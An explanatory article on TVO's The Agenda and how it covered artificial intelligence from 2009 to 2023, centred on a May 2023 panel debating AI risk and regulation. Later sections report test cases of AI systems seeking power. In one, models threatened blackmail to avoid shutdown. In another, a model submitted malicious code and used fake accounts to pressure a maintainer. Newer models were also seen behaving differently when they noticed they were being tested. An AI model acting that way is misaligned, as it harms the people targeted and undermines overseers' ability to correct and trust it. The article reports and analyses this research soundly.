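# TVO's The Agenda with Steve Paikin and its coverage of artificial intelligence

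## The program and the surviving record of its AI episodes

*The Agenda with Steve Paikin* was an hour-long current-affairs program on TVO, the public educational broadcaster of Ontario, Canada. It ran on weeknights from 25 September 2006 to 27 June 2025, for 19 seasons. Most of its time went to politics, the economy, health care and schools. Artificial intelligence was one of hundreds of subjects, but the program returned to it repeatedly. A panel discussed robots in 2009, and in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, another debated whether AI threatens humanity. Because the host and format changed little in between, the episodes can be used to compare how one general-interest outlet covered the subject over fourteen years, though the uneven surviving record limits the comparison.

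### TVO and how the program worked

TVO is the everyday name of the Ontario Educational Communications Authority. According to TVO's *Financial Statements for the year ended March 31, 2025* (2025), it is a government-owned Crown corporation, which a provincial act created in June 1970 to make and distribute educational programs. The province still pays for most of it. In the year to March 2025, government grants provided C$60.8 million of TVO's C$73.7 million revenue, about 83%. Donations and sponsorships brought in another C$4.9 million, and course and test fees C$4.5 million. The money also supports an online high school and a free mathematics tutoring service, and all of TVO's content and programming cost C$22.4 million that year. The accounts give no separate figure for The Agenda. They also list no advertising revenue, which probably helps explain how a nightly program could spend half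 an hour on one question.

Steve Paikin, a political journalist who joined TVO in 1992, hosted The Agenda from its first season to its last. The program began in 2006, not 1996, and replaced *Studio 2*, a nightly newsmagazine that Paikin had co-hosted from 1994 until it ended on 30 June 2006. Nam Kiwanuka became second host in 2016, filling in when Paikin was away and hosting the summer run, so Paikin did not conduct every interview. According to TVO (2025), Jeyan Jeganathan also co-hosted from 2017, but *TMU Alumnus Jeyan Jeganathan Becomes TVO Host of The Rundown* (Pen, 2025) describes him as a field producer and reporter.

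The program aired at 8 p.m. and again at 11, and each hour usually covered no more than two topics. Some nights had only one, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Steve Paikin* notes, and Paikin said that no subject of public importance was too complex for the show. The typical item was a long interview or a panel. For example, a podcast directory, *Explore every episode of the podcast The Rundown*, lists two panels from 11 June 2025, a 25-minute one on taxing millionaires and a 30-minute one on populism, each with three guests. In a half-hour panel, each of three guests gets perhaps eight or nine minutes, which is generous for television but short for a dispute that depends on technical detail, as disputes about AI tend to.

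Some episodes departed from this pattern. For a period the program aired live once a month from the University of Toronto's Munk Centre for International Studies, with questions from the audience. After TVO cancelled the lecture series *Big Ideas* in 2012, The Agenda carried some of the lectures. In the program's last years, #onpoli, TVO's podcast on Ontario politics, filled the first half of Friday's hour.

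On 22 April 2025, TVO (2025) announced that the current season would be the last, and that Paikin and the station had agreed on this three years earlier, when they signed his final contract. Paikin gave workload as the reason. In a column excerpted in Toronto Mike's *The Agenda Ends* (2025), he called anchoring a daily program "a seven-day-a-week job", with research, booking and writing until 11 p.m. or later on most nights. TVO's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) places the decision within a "digital-first" strategy aimed at people aged 25 to 44, which is compatible with Paikin's explanation.

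The successor is *The Rundown*, a half-hour weekday program hosted by Jeganathan. It probably began in autumn 2025, though sources differ. TVO invited viewers to watch a "countdown to The Rundown" from 20 October, with the team trying out ideas on air. Pen, writing on 6 November, describes the show as just launching and mentions an interview that aired on 30 October. Two podcast trailers give later start dates for episodes. The one listed on *Explore every episode of the podcast The Rundown* gives 19 January 2026, and the one in the old Agenda feed gives 9 March.

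The episode numbers are also more consistent with an autumn start than a January one. In the podcast feed for TVO's *The Rundown*, the episode of 26 June 2026 is number 115 of the first season. Episodes came out about four times a week in both winter and June, and at that rate a January start could not have produced many more than 90. TVO (2026) announced that the second season would open on 8 September 2026.

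### AI research in Toronto and Montreal

An Ontario program had an unusual advantage in covering AI because some of the people who built modern AI worked nearby. Their field was machine learning, in which a computer improves at a task by using examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer gives the software thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Neural networks, one family of machine learning methods, do this with layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells.

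Many computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks by the late 1990s, but Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the University of Toronto in 1987, and Yoshua Bengio, who joined the Université de Montréal in 1993, kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks soon became the dominant approach in the field, and Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with the French researcher Yann LeCun.

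By then companies were hiring away AI researchers, as Google had done with Hinton in 2013, and governments in Canada began spending money to keep them. The federal budget of March 2017 put C$125 million into a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, administered by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. Much of the money went to three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal, which grew out of Bengio's laboratory, and the new Vector Institute in Toronto. Vector opened on 30 March 2017 with Hinton as its chief scientific adviser. Ontario put in C$50 million, and companies pledged more than C$80 million. The federal budget of 2021 extended the strategy with up to C$443.8 million over ten years.

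TVO's head office on Yonge Street is on the same subway line as the University of Toronto, so producers could invite machine-learning researchers from nearby. That proximity doesn't show that Hinton or Bengio was a guest on any given night. Ontario is both TVO's main funder and a founding funder of Vector, so the program discussed public money for AI while receiving money from the same government. That is not evidence of pressure on the coverage.

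Until late 2022, most viewers met machine learning only inside other products, such as search engines and photo apps. That changed with the large language model, a machine-learning system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of a passage, then use people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI put one online for free, called ChatGPT. From then on, viewers at home could check some of a guest's claims about AI the same evening.

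ChatGPT also brought an older worry, existential risk, into the ordinary news. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The concern is that a later system, better than people at planning and persuasion, might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people might be unable to stop it. Hardly anyone thought a chatbot of 2022 could cause such a catastrophe. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said publicly that they took the possibility seriously, which made a question from philosophy seminars something of a local story in Toronto.

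### What can still be consulted

Video is the best evidence of what was said in the program's AI episodes. TVO put broadcasts on its website, along with transcripts of at least some segments. After one appearance, the law professor Michael Geist directed readers to the full video on TVO's site and noted that only a portion was on YouTube. A clip of an AI panel on the TVO Today YouTube channel may therefore omit important parts of the discussion.

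The website is not a fixed archive either. TVO has been redesigning TVO.org to give more prominence to its newer digital series while cutting back on articles and columns. TVO's *Business Plan* (2026) schedules another overhaul of the TVO Today site and apps, for fiscal 2028 in one line and fiscal 2029 in another. Old pages often disappear in redesigns, and TVO has no accounting reason to preserve them. Under the accounting policy in its financial statements, a children's program that TVO produces counts as an asset for four years, while a current-affairs program is an expense from the start. An old panel on AI therefore has no book value, though the policy doesn't determine which programs TVO keeps.

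Only some of the audio survives. TVO handed The Agenda's podcast feed to The Rundown in March 2026, and the feed still contains items from June 2025, including the farewell episodes. Apple's page for TVO's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin (Audio)* shows 103 episodes for the years 2006 to 2025. That is a small fraction of the show's output, since a single season could run to more than 200 broadcasts. The fraction is even smaller than the count suggests because TVO posted each interview or panel as its own episode. Dates in the feed can also differ from broadcast dates. Paikin's sign-off, for example, aired on 27 June 2025 but is dated 28 June in the feed.

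Much of the surviving record from the years before ChatGPT consists of episode listings, which give a title and date and sometimes a short description. Guides with descriptions exist for 2017 to 2020. One public guide, *Is The Agenda with Steve Paikin coming back?*, counts 733 broadcasts, which at the program's usual pace reaches back to about autumn 2017. It lists nothing between 4 January 2021 and 4 September 2023, a 32-month gap in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and The Agenda held its debate on whether AI threatens humanity. After the gap, the guide lists five broadcasts with titles and 37 with only labels such as "Episode 6", and it gives 31 October 2023 as the end of the show. *TVO's 'The Agenda with Steve Paikin' to end after 19 seasons* (Gheciu, 2025) and TVO's own announcements show that this date is twenty months too early. Someone who searched only this guide could easily conclude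 that The Agenda never covered ChatGPT.

Even a good listing is limited evidence of what an episode contained. The title for 3 April 2020 includes "AI Tracking COVID-19", which is decent evidence that TVO billed an item on that subject for that night. It does not show who appeared, whether they thought the tracking worked, or what Paikin asked them. It is also not firm proof that the item aired as billed. The same guide lists a segment called "A Future for Foster Kids" on both 30 January and 3 February 2020, which could be a repeat, a postponement or an error.

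A description is better, because it usually gives the question and often names the guests. But it is written to attract an audience, and it sometimes misspells names. One blurb for The Rundown spells the name of Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, as "Tiff Maklem". Only a recording or transcript shows what a guest argued, how the others replied and who conceded points.

A listing that doesn't mention AI is even weaker evidence of what an episode covered. In June 2026 The Rundown posted an episode called "Why Are So Many Young Men Suffering in Silence?" Its second half is about lonely people who turn to AI chatbots for company, which the title doesn't mention. The guide to The Agenda has the same limitation. Until June 2020 many of its titles join two items with an ampersand. From September 2020 most name only one, either because the program had moved to a single topic on those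 nights or because whoever compiled the guide left the second one out. If the second item was left out, the guide would not show an AI item in the second half of the hour.

Keywords help only some of the time. In TVO's feed, the episode about young men is tagged "AI companionship", but one about who should run municipal water systems is tagged with wind, solar and nuclear power. Any count of The Agenda's AI episodes based on titles is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be much higher.

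## AI on the program before ChatGPT: robots, jobs, art and forecasting, 2009 to 2022

### The 2009 panel on robots and evolution

The Agenda's earliest known discussion of AI was "Robotics Revolution and the Future of Evolution", a special edition held before a live audience on 22 October 2009 at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario. It may have aired live, since the event notice, Perimeter Institute's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* (2009), gives a start time of 8 p.m., the program's usual slot. The institute's archive of talks lists the event under the participants' names, as Belfiore, Lipson and colleagues (2009), *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*.

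Paikin had four guests. Michael Belfiore was a journalist who wrote about military research and private spaceflight, and Cory Doctorow was a Toronto-born science fiction writer. Hod Lipson, an engineer at Cornell University, was known for robots designed by simulated evolution, in which a computer generates many random designs, keeps the ones that move best, varies them and repeats. The fourth guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biography on the Perimeter Institute's site, describes him as an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for AI. That organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on self-improving AI and superintelligence when few academics did.

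No transcript or written account of the discussion appears to be public. The abstract consists of four questions: how robotics will change people's lives, whether AI-driven robots will speed up human evolution, why anyone would want a more robotized society, and whether people have any choice. It doesn't indicate how any of the four guests answered.

Yudkowsky's views from that period are well documented, though. In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, because each improvement could make the next one easier. Yudkowsky thought that such a system's goals would depend on how its programmers had built it, although people tend to imagine it with human motives. A mistake in specifying those goals could kill everyone, even if the system didn't hate people,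 because it might have some other use for the matter they are made of. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers should work out how to give an AI safe goals before anyone builds a powerful one.

Some version of this argument probably came up in Waterloo, since Yudkowsky was known for it. But the discussion was billed as being about robots and human evolution, and Yudkowsky was concerned with software, which can be dangerous without a robot body. Four guests shared the time, so the argument may have got only a few minutes.

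### AI risk in 2015, and Hinton in 2016

On 26 February 2015, The Agenda aired a panel called "Rise of the Machines?" that dealt directly with AI risk. Omohundro (2015), one of the guests, wrote a few days later in *Ontario television discussion of the "Rise of the Machines?"* that the panel discussed the benefits and risks of AI and whether recent warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others were justified. More than eight years before its May 2023 debate, the program was therefore already covering whether people should fear AI.

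The guests were well chosen for a disagreement. Yoshua Bengio and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, were building AI systems. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, had argued in a 2013 book that advanced AI could end the human era. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had written one of the standard arguments for worrying about power-seeking, a system's tendency to gain resources and keep its options open because both help with almost any goal.

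Omohundro's 2008 paper on the subject uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown serves that goal, as does getting more computing power. Nobody has to program in a desire to survive or acquire things. But the argument assumes a system that plans ahead and consistently pursues a fixed goal, and the neural networks of 2015 mostly did narrower jobs such as labelling pictures and transcribing speech. A researcher could therefore accept Omohundro's logic and still think the worry premature.

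Omohundro listed the participants in his post but did not summarize what they said, so it is unknown whether Bengio or Veloso took that position on air. The post links to the video on TVO's site. Bengio's part of the recording would be especially valuable because it would show what he thought about the danger eight years before he publicly took existential risk seriously.

The evidence that Geoffrey Hinton appeared in March 2016 is weaker. The University of Toronto's *The code that runs our lives* (2016), a media notice dated 4 March, introduces a video about his work on deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. It mentions that Google was using the work in its search engine. It doesn't mention TVO, The Agenda or Paikin, so it can't confirm that Hinton was on the program. It also doesn't describe how he explained deep learning or mention danger, but it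 is only two sentences long, so the omission of danger is very weak evidence about the interview. The university's *The Godfather in Conversation*, which came after ChatGPT, introduced Hinton as someone warning about existential threats to humanity.

### How often AI came up, 2017 to 2020

The episode listings from September 2017 onward are good enough for a count. The count below includes items whose title or description mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning, robots, automation or self-driving vehicles, provided that technology is the subject or the tool under discussion. Two qualifying items in the same hour count separately.

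The Agenda broadcast 619 episodes in the three seasons from September 2017 to June 2020, and listings survive for 499 of them. The 2017–18 guide, *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*, lists all 206 episodes. For 2018–19, epguides.tv's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* lists only 96 of 210, with none between 17 January and 23 June 2019. TVmaze's *Season 14* lists 185 of the 203 episodes from 2019–20, and other listings add 12 more. Thirteen items qualify, in 12 episodes, or about 2.4% of those listed.

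| Date | Item | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov 2017 | Policy for the Age of AI | Developing AI responsibly |
| 6 Dec 2017 | Robots vs. Jobs | Automation and job losses |
| 7 Mar 2018 | Can Machines Be Funny? | Comedy with robots |
| 7 Mar 2018 | The Era of AI Art | AI as rival or tool for artists |
| 29 Mar 2018 | Concerns Over Driverless Cars | Self-driving cars after a death |
| 9 May 2018 | Tracking Ontario Voters | Opinion polling with AI |
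| 4 Oct 2019 | Polling Update | AI polling, federal election |
| 23 Oct 2019 | Canada After the Vote | How the AI forecast did |
| 3 Apr 2020 | AI Tracking COVID-19 | Following the spread of the virus |
| 1 May 2020 | AI Pandemic Insights | AI polling on the pandemic |
| 27 May 2020 | Big Issues on the Minds of Canadians | AI polling on policy |
| 5 Jun 2020 | Polling the Pandemic | AI polling on the pandemic |
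| 9 Jun 2020 | What Canadians Think of the BLM Protests | AI polling on race and policing |

The true number is probably higher. If AI came up as often in the 120 unlisted episodes as in the listed ones, it came up in about three of them. Also, 21 of the listings for 2018–19 have titles but no descriptions. One of these, "The Hidden Online Labour Market", from December 2018, could be about the people who label data for AI systems, or about freelance work unrelated to AI.

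The rule also excludes some close cases. One is a December 2019 interview with the economist Armine Yalnizyan about the changing nature of work. Automation may well have come up, but the description doesn't mention it. Others are items on ticket-buying bots and on people who implant technology in their bodies, and an October 2017 item called "Big Tech's Existential Threat", which was about the harm that companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google do to people's lives. That title would mislead anyone searching the listings for early coverage of existential risk from AI.

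None of the 13 descriptions mentions human extinction or loss of control over AI. Guests may still have raised these topics, but the omission suggests that producers had moved on from the question they put to the 2015 panel. The descriptions from 2017–18 concern effects that viewers could already see or expect soon, and by 2019–20 AI was mostly a means of learning about other subjects. The last two years before ChatGPT are much less clear because of the gap in the listings.

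### Policy, work, art and driverless cars

"Policy for the Age of AI" aired less than eight months after Ottawa announced its national AI strategy. Its one-line description is about how to ensure that AI is developed responsibly, which implies that development will go ahead. In 2009 the program had at least advertised the question of whether people have a choice. The guests' names don't appear in the listing or the other surviving records of the episode. The AI segment shared the hour with an item on high-tech urban neighbourhoods.

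The description of "Robots vs. Jobs", three weeks later, is about whether advances in automation will lead to "further job losses". The word "further" implies that automation had already eliminated jobs. Few economists would dispute that for particular factories and offices, but in 2017 they disagreed about the total. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A 2016 study for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated 9% across those members.

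Most of that gap comes from the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, whereas the OECD study looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. A bookkeeper whose software does the arithmetic may still spend half the day chasing invoices and calming clients, so under the OECD's method that job changes without disappearing. This is a good reason to distrust the higher number, but workers could still lose their jobs. If software does half of everyone's tasks, an employer may need half as many people, unless lower prices bring in enough new business to keep them occupied. Both figures measured what machines might be able to do, not what employers would choose to buy, so neither was a forecast of unemployment. It is unknown which of these points The Agenda's guests made.

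The first of two items on 7 March 2018 featured Kory Mathewson, a doctoral student at the University of Alberta who worked on interactive machine learning and performed improvised comedy with robots. In Mathewson's stage work with the researcher Piotr Mirowski, a program trained on film subtitles generated replies to the human actor's lines, and a robot spoke them. Many of the replies made little sense, and much of the comedy came from the human performer having to treat each one as if it belonged in the scene.

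An act like this supports the view that AI is a tool for artists, because the show would fail without a skilled human. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could ever replace artists. The human was needed partly because the software was bad at conversation, and software improves. The second item that night took up this question. Its description in *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* says that automation might displace creative people or that algorithms might be another instrument for them, and it extends the subject from comedy to visual art, music and literature. The two views are compatible to some extent, since a composer can use a program as an instrument while an advertising agency uses the same program to avoid hiring a composer.

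Driverless cars were the only case in which a death prompted the discussion. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Agenda discussed the future of such cars on 29 March, before investigators had published any findings, so its guests could not have known what went wrong. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

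### Polly, the AI pollster

Seven of the 13 items are about opinion polling with AI. The first, in May 2018, was about an Ontario company using customized AI to poll voters, almost certainly Advanced Symbolics. Its chief executive, Erin Kelly, appeared later that month as The Agenda's election pollster. Kelly was the guest or the source of the data in the other six, all from 2019–20. The count excludes four more of Kelly's appearances, two in 2018 and two in October 2019, only because their descriptions don't mention AI.

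Advanced Symbolics called its software Polly. Conventional pollsters question a sample of people, whereas Polly estimates opinion from public social media posts. Polly's method can be fast, and it avoids people refusing to answer the phone. However, people who post about politics may differ from people who vote, and the software has to infer opinions from text that may be sarcastic or off topic.

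On 23 October 2019, two days after the federal election, The Agenda brought Kelly back to discuss how well Polly had predicted the overall result and some of the 338 seats. Kelly headed the company that sold Polly, and TVmaze's description of the episode includes no independent pollster. The description also doesn't give the forecast or show how accurate it was.

During the pandemic, Kelly reported Polly's findings on a universal basic income, relief for businesses and a ban on assault rifles, and then on the Black Lives Matter protests and the movement to defund the police. The podcast listing *The Agenda with Steve Paikin (Video)* gives the protest item a length of 21 minutes and 37 seconds, more than twice what a guest on a three-person panel would usually get. There was no vote to check the findings against, so viewers had to trust the software's reading of public opinion unless they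 looked up ordinary surveys for comparison.

"AI Tracking COVID-19", from 3 April 2020, covered a different use of AI. Systems of this kind search news reports, health bulletins and travel data for signs of where a disease is spreading. The next item that night was about whether messages on physical distancing had helped to flatten the curve. It may have used Polly too, since a later TVO blurb mentions a check-in with the software at the beginning of April.

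## The May 2023 debate on whether AI threatens humanity

The Agenda returned to AI risk on 11 May 2023, when Paikin opened a panel by asking whether it was time to put the brakes on AI. A letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had helped prompt the question. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers among the signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk soon launched a new AI company, xAI.

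At the beginning of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. He told a conference that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. He was less definite in a University of Toronto video, where he said that people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, "but maybe not", and that far more researchers were working on improving AI than on how to control it.

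Both of the main written accounts of the panel are partial. One is a condensed version of the conversation published by the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, and the other is *Risk and uncertainty*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute news item with quotations from the broadcast. Rotman's editors cut material and seem to have changed some wording. In their version, Hadfield says "As indicated earlier, I signed that letter", but the text doesn't mention her signing it before then. Harris recommends experts in "technological safety", while the institute's account has "technical safety", the usual name for a research field. One of Harris's answers also runs into a stray pull quote from another article about an "Indigenous worldview". The two accounts agree in substance where they overlap, but phrases that appear only in Rotman's may not be exactly what viewers heard.

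### What the guests argued

Jérémie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had hired in late 2022 to study AI's security risks. Harris argued that AI had moved much closer to human level in three years, that more data and computing power might take it past that level, and that even the possibility of this should change how society plans. One danger was misuse, since better systems let malicious people do more damage, and Harris said that people who couldn't code were already producing malware. The other was a catastrophic accident, in which an advanced system seeks power that nobody meant it to have. Harris also saw an opportunity for control. Training the best models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations could do it and governments could watch them.

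Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, thought AI was moving too slowly. He argued that if AI is going to help cure cancer, people will die waiting for it, and said that existing drug-approval rules already cause deaths. He called the pause letter "a piece of hysteria" and was more worried about "incompetent, stupid AI making consequential decisions" now. His remedy was to improve the systems and let the public use them, so that many people could find the faults. He expected human-level AI eventually, but thought it was still very far off.

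Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor, directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute and was also a senior policy adviser at OpenAI. Hadfield agreed with Domingos about the benefits, but pointed out that medical research goes through a system of trials and approvals, and AI had no equivalent. Hadfield had signed the pause letter to start a public discussion and did not think a pause was essential. Private laboratories were deciding how their models should behave and when to release them, and Hadfield wanted those decisions made democratically.

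Hadfield worried more about autonomous agents than about a machine developing its own goals and setting out to kill everyone, which she did not expect. These agents, programs that act without a person approving each step, were already trading on financial markets and screening job applicants. They could cause harm without superhuman intelligence. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs that were simple by 2023 standards helped send the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss within minutes.

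### Do AI systems seek power?

Domingos quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, saying that "AIs don't want anything". Paikin read a LeCun tweet arguing that engineers can design systems that are both superintelligent and submissive. LeCun defended this position again in Toronto on 22 June, against Yoshua Bengio among others. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing in the audience towards the sceptics.

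Harris replied that power-seeking was an inference from evidence. Some of that evidence was mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, the best actions for most possible goals are ones that keep options open. Suppose a system can turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, from where it can reach any of three others. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four. Being switched off is like turning left. But training doesn't produce goals at random, so the theorem can't show that a particular system will seek power.

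The experimental evidence for power-seeking was thin in May 2023. Anthropic researchers had found that larger language models more often gave answers in favour of gaining resources or preserving their goals, but giving such an answer is different from acting on it. Harris praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders to test GPT-4 for power-seeking, but those testers found it ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Harris's statement that research had "very robustly addressed" the objections was therefore too strong. Many researchers also had doubts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers on whether at least some leading systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent put below even odds.

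Domingos's second argument was that a learning system only optimizes what people tell it to, because engineers control its objective function, the score that training tries to raise. This doesn't answer the concern, since Steve Omohundro's chess robot was also pursuing the goal its makers chose. Domingos also said that AI's solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. That is true of a timetable or a formal proof, but much less true of a business strategy or of thousands of actions that an agent takes on a company's network.

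Tests since then have given Harris's position more support. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has cited this kind of behaviour to explain why he disagrees with LeCun. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

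A 2026 case is harder to dismiss as artificial. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and cyber safeguards were turned off. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. This does not show a general drive for power, since the model may have misbehaved only to finish a task. But Harris's argument was about harmful means to ordinary ends, and the claim that AIs don't want anything offers little reassurance if they can behave this way regardless.

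### Regulating AI or its uses

Domingos compared regulating AI itself to regulating quantum mechanics. Governments don't restrict the physics, but they do regulate nuclear plants, and Domingos thought they should likewise regulate particular uses of AI. This approach works when the harm depends on the setting. Employment law can penalize the use of a discriminatory hiring program, however it was built. But a large language model is a product that a company makes and sells, and the same model can write a recipe or malware. Criminals won't apply for permission to misuse it, so the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach in advance.

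Hadfield made a modest proposal for an AI registry. Companies would give the government basic facts about their large models, including how they had trained them, but would not have to publish the information. Hadfield compared this to registering corporations and cars. If a training method turned out to be dangerous, officials would know which companies were using it.

Domingos objected that nobody yet knew what real AI would look like, so rules written in advance would almost certainly be wrong. This objection is stronger against detailed safety standards than against a registry, which is useful partly because officials don't know what is coming. But a registry can't stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and it would be of little use without people able to act on the information in it. Domingos and Hadfield agreed that governments would need their own AI to oversee companies' AI.

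Canada's Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had passed second reading in the House of Commons less than three weeks before the panel. The act dealt mainly with "high-impact" systems, which is closer to Domingos's approach, although the government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

New York has come closer to Hadfield's idea. The state has opened registration for large AI developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above US$500 million will also have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The register covers companies, but Hadfield wanted the state to have a record of the models too.

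### Smarter systems and the printing press

Domingos said that "stupid AI is unsafe AI", and he is right about one large class of accidents. Better software might have braked in time to save Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in 2018. But making AI smarter doesn't help with misuse, which Domingos also considered a real danger, because a more capable model is also more useful to criminals. It also doesn't help if a competent system is pursuing the wrong goal.

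Later expert opinion is mostly against Domingos. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts put AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, at or near the top for severity. On average they gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The UK institute's replays are more favourable to Domingos, since newer Claude models attacked less often. But the newer models also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

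Paikin asked why AI should be different from the printing press, the cotton gin or the steam engine, whose effects people discovered by using them. Domingos thought it wasn't very different, and he welcomed its unpredictability because nobody foresees the best uses of a technology. Hadfield said the difference was speed, since car regulation took about 50 years to develop, whereas ChatGPT could already do in minutes some legal work that would take a lawyer a week. Harris said human intelligence had been the one constant through all the earlier inventions, and a machine smarter than people would end that.

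Learning from use is a good policy only if society can survive its early mistakes and has time to correct them. Even then, the cotton gin is not a reassuring precedent, because it made cotton so profitable that it helped entrench American slavery. Events have favoured Hadfield's view of the speed of AI progress. Researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but it took about three. By October 2026, Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* was citing a *Le Monde* headline about OpenAI that included the words "They have annihilated my field of research". Domingos's claim that we were "very far" from human-level AI looks much more doubtful than it did in 2023.

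### The 48% figure and the airplane

Harris told viewers that 48% of AI researchers in a recent poll had put the catastrophic risk from AI at 10% or more. Harris asked them to imagine boarding a plane that half of its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing.

The 48% figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 48% are those who gave the worst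 outcome at least a 10% chance. The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero.

Harris's claim was a selective but fair use of the survey. It left out the median, the answers of zero and the assumption that such machines will exist. "Catastrophic" is vaguer than the survey's wording and, if anything, milder.

The airplane comparison has larger problems. It wasn't new. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a *New York Times* essay co-written by Tristan Harris, not Jérémie, had opened with it seven weeks earlier. Giansiracusa (2023) objected the day after the essay appeared that flight safety is based on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". Aircraft engineers would also be judging a plane they had built, whereas the researchers were guessing about a machine nobody had designed.

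Giansiracusa is right that the 10% deserves less trust than an engineer's calculation. But that is a weak argument for boarding, since no regulator would let a plane carry passengers if its builders had no data and disagreed this much. A better objection is that a passenger loses little by staying on the ground, while Domingos believed that people would die if AI were delayed.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with six publication venues, 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. On the question Harris had cited, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The survey also put more direct questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, to separate groups:

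| Question | 2022: answers, mean, median | 2023: answers, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559, 14%, 5% | 2,704, 9%, 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI | 149, 15.7%, 5% | 1,321, 16.2%, 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162, 20.5%, 10% | 661, 19.4%, 10% |
| The same, from future AI within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 14.4%, 5% |

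The third row shows why the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet respondents gave it a higher median estimate in both years. Different people answered each question, but the repeated gap suggests that a vivid description raises the estimate. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example from another study, in which changing how researchers asked about AI risk moved college graduates' estimates by almost six orders of magnitude.

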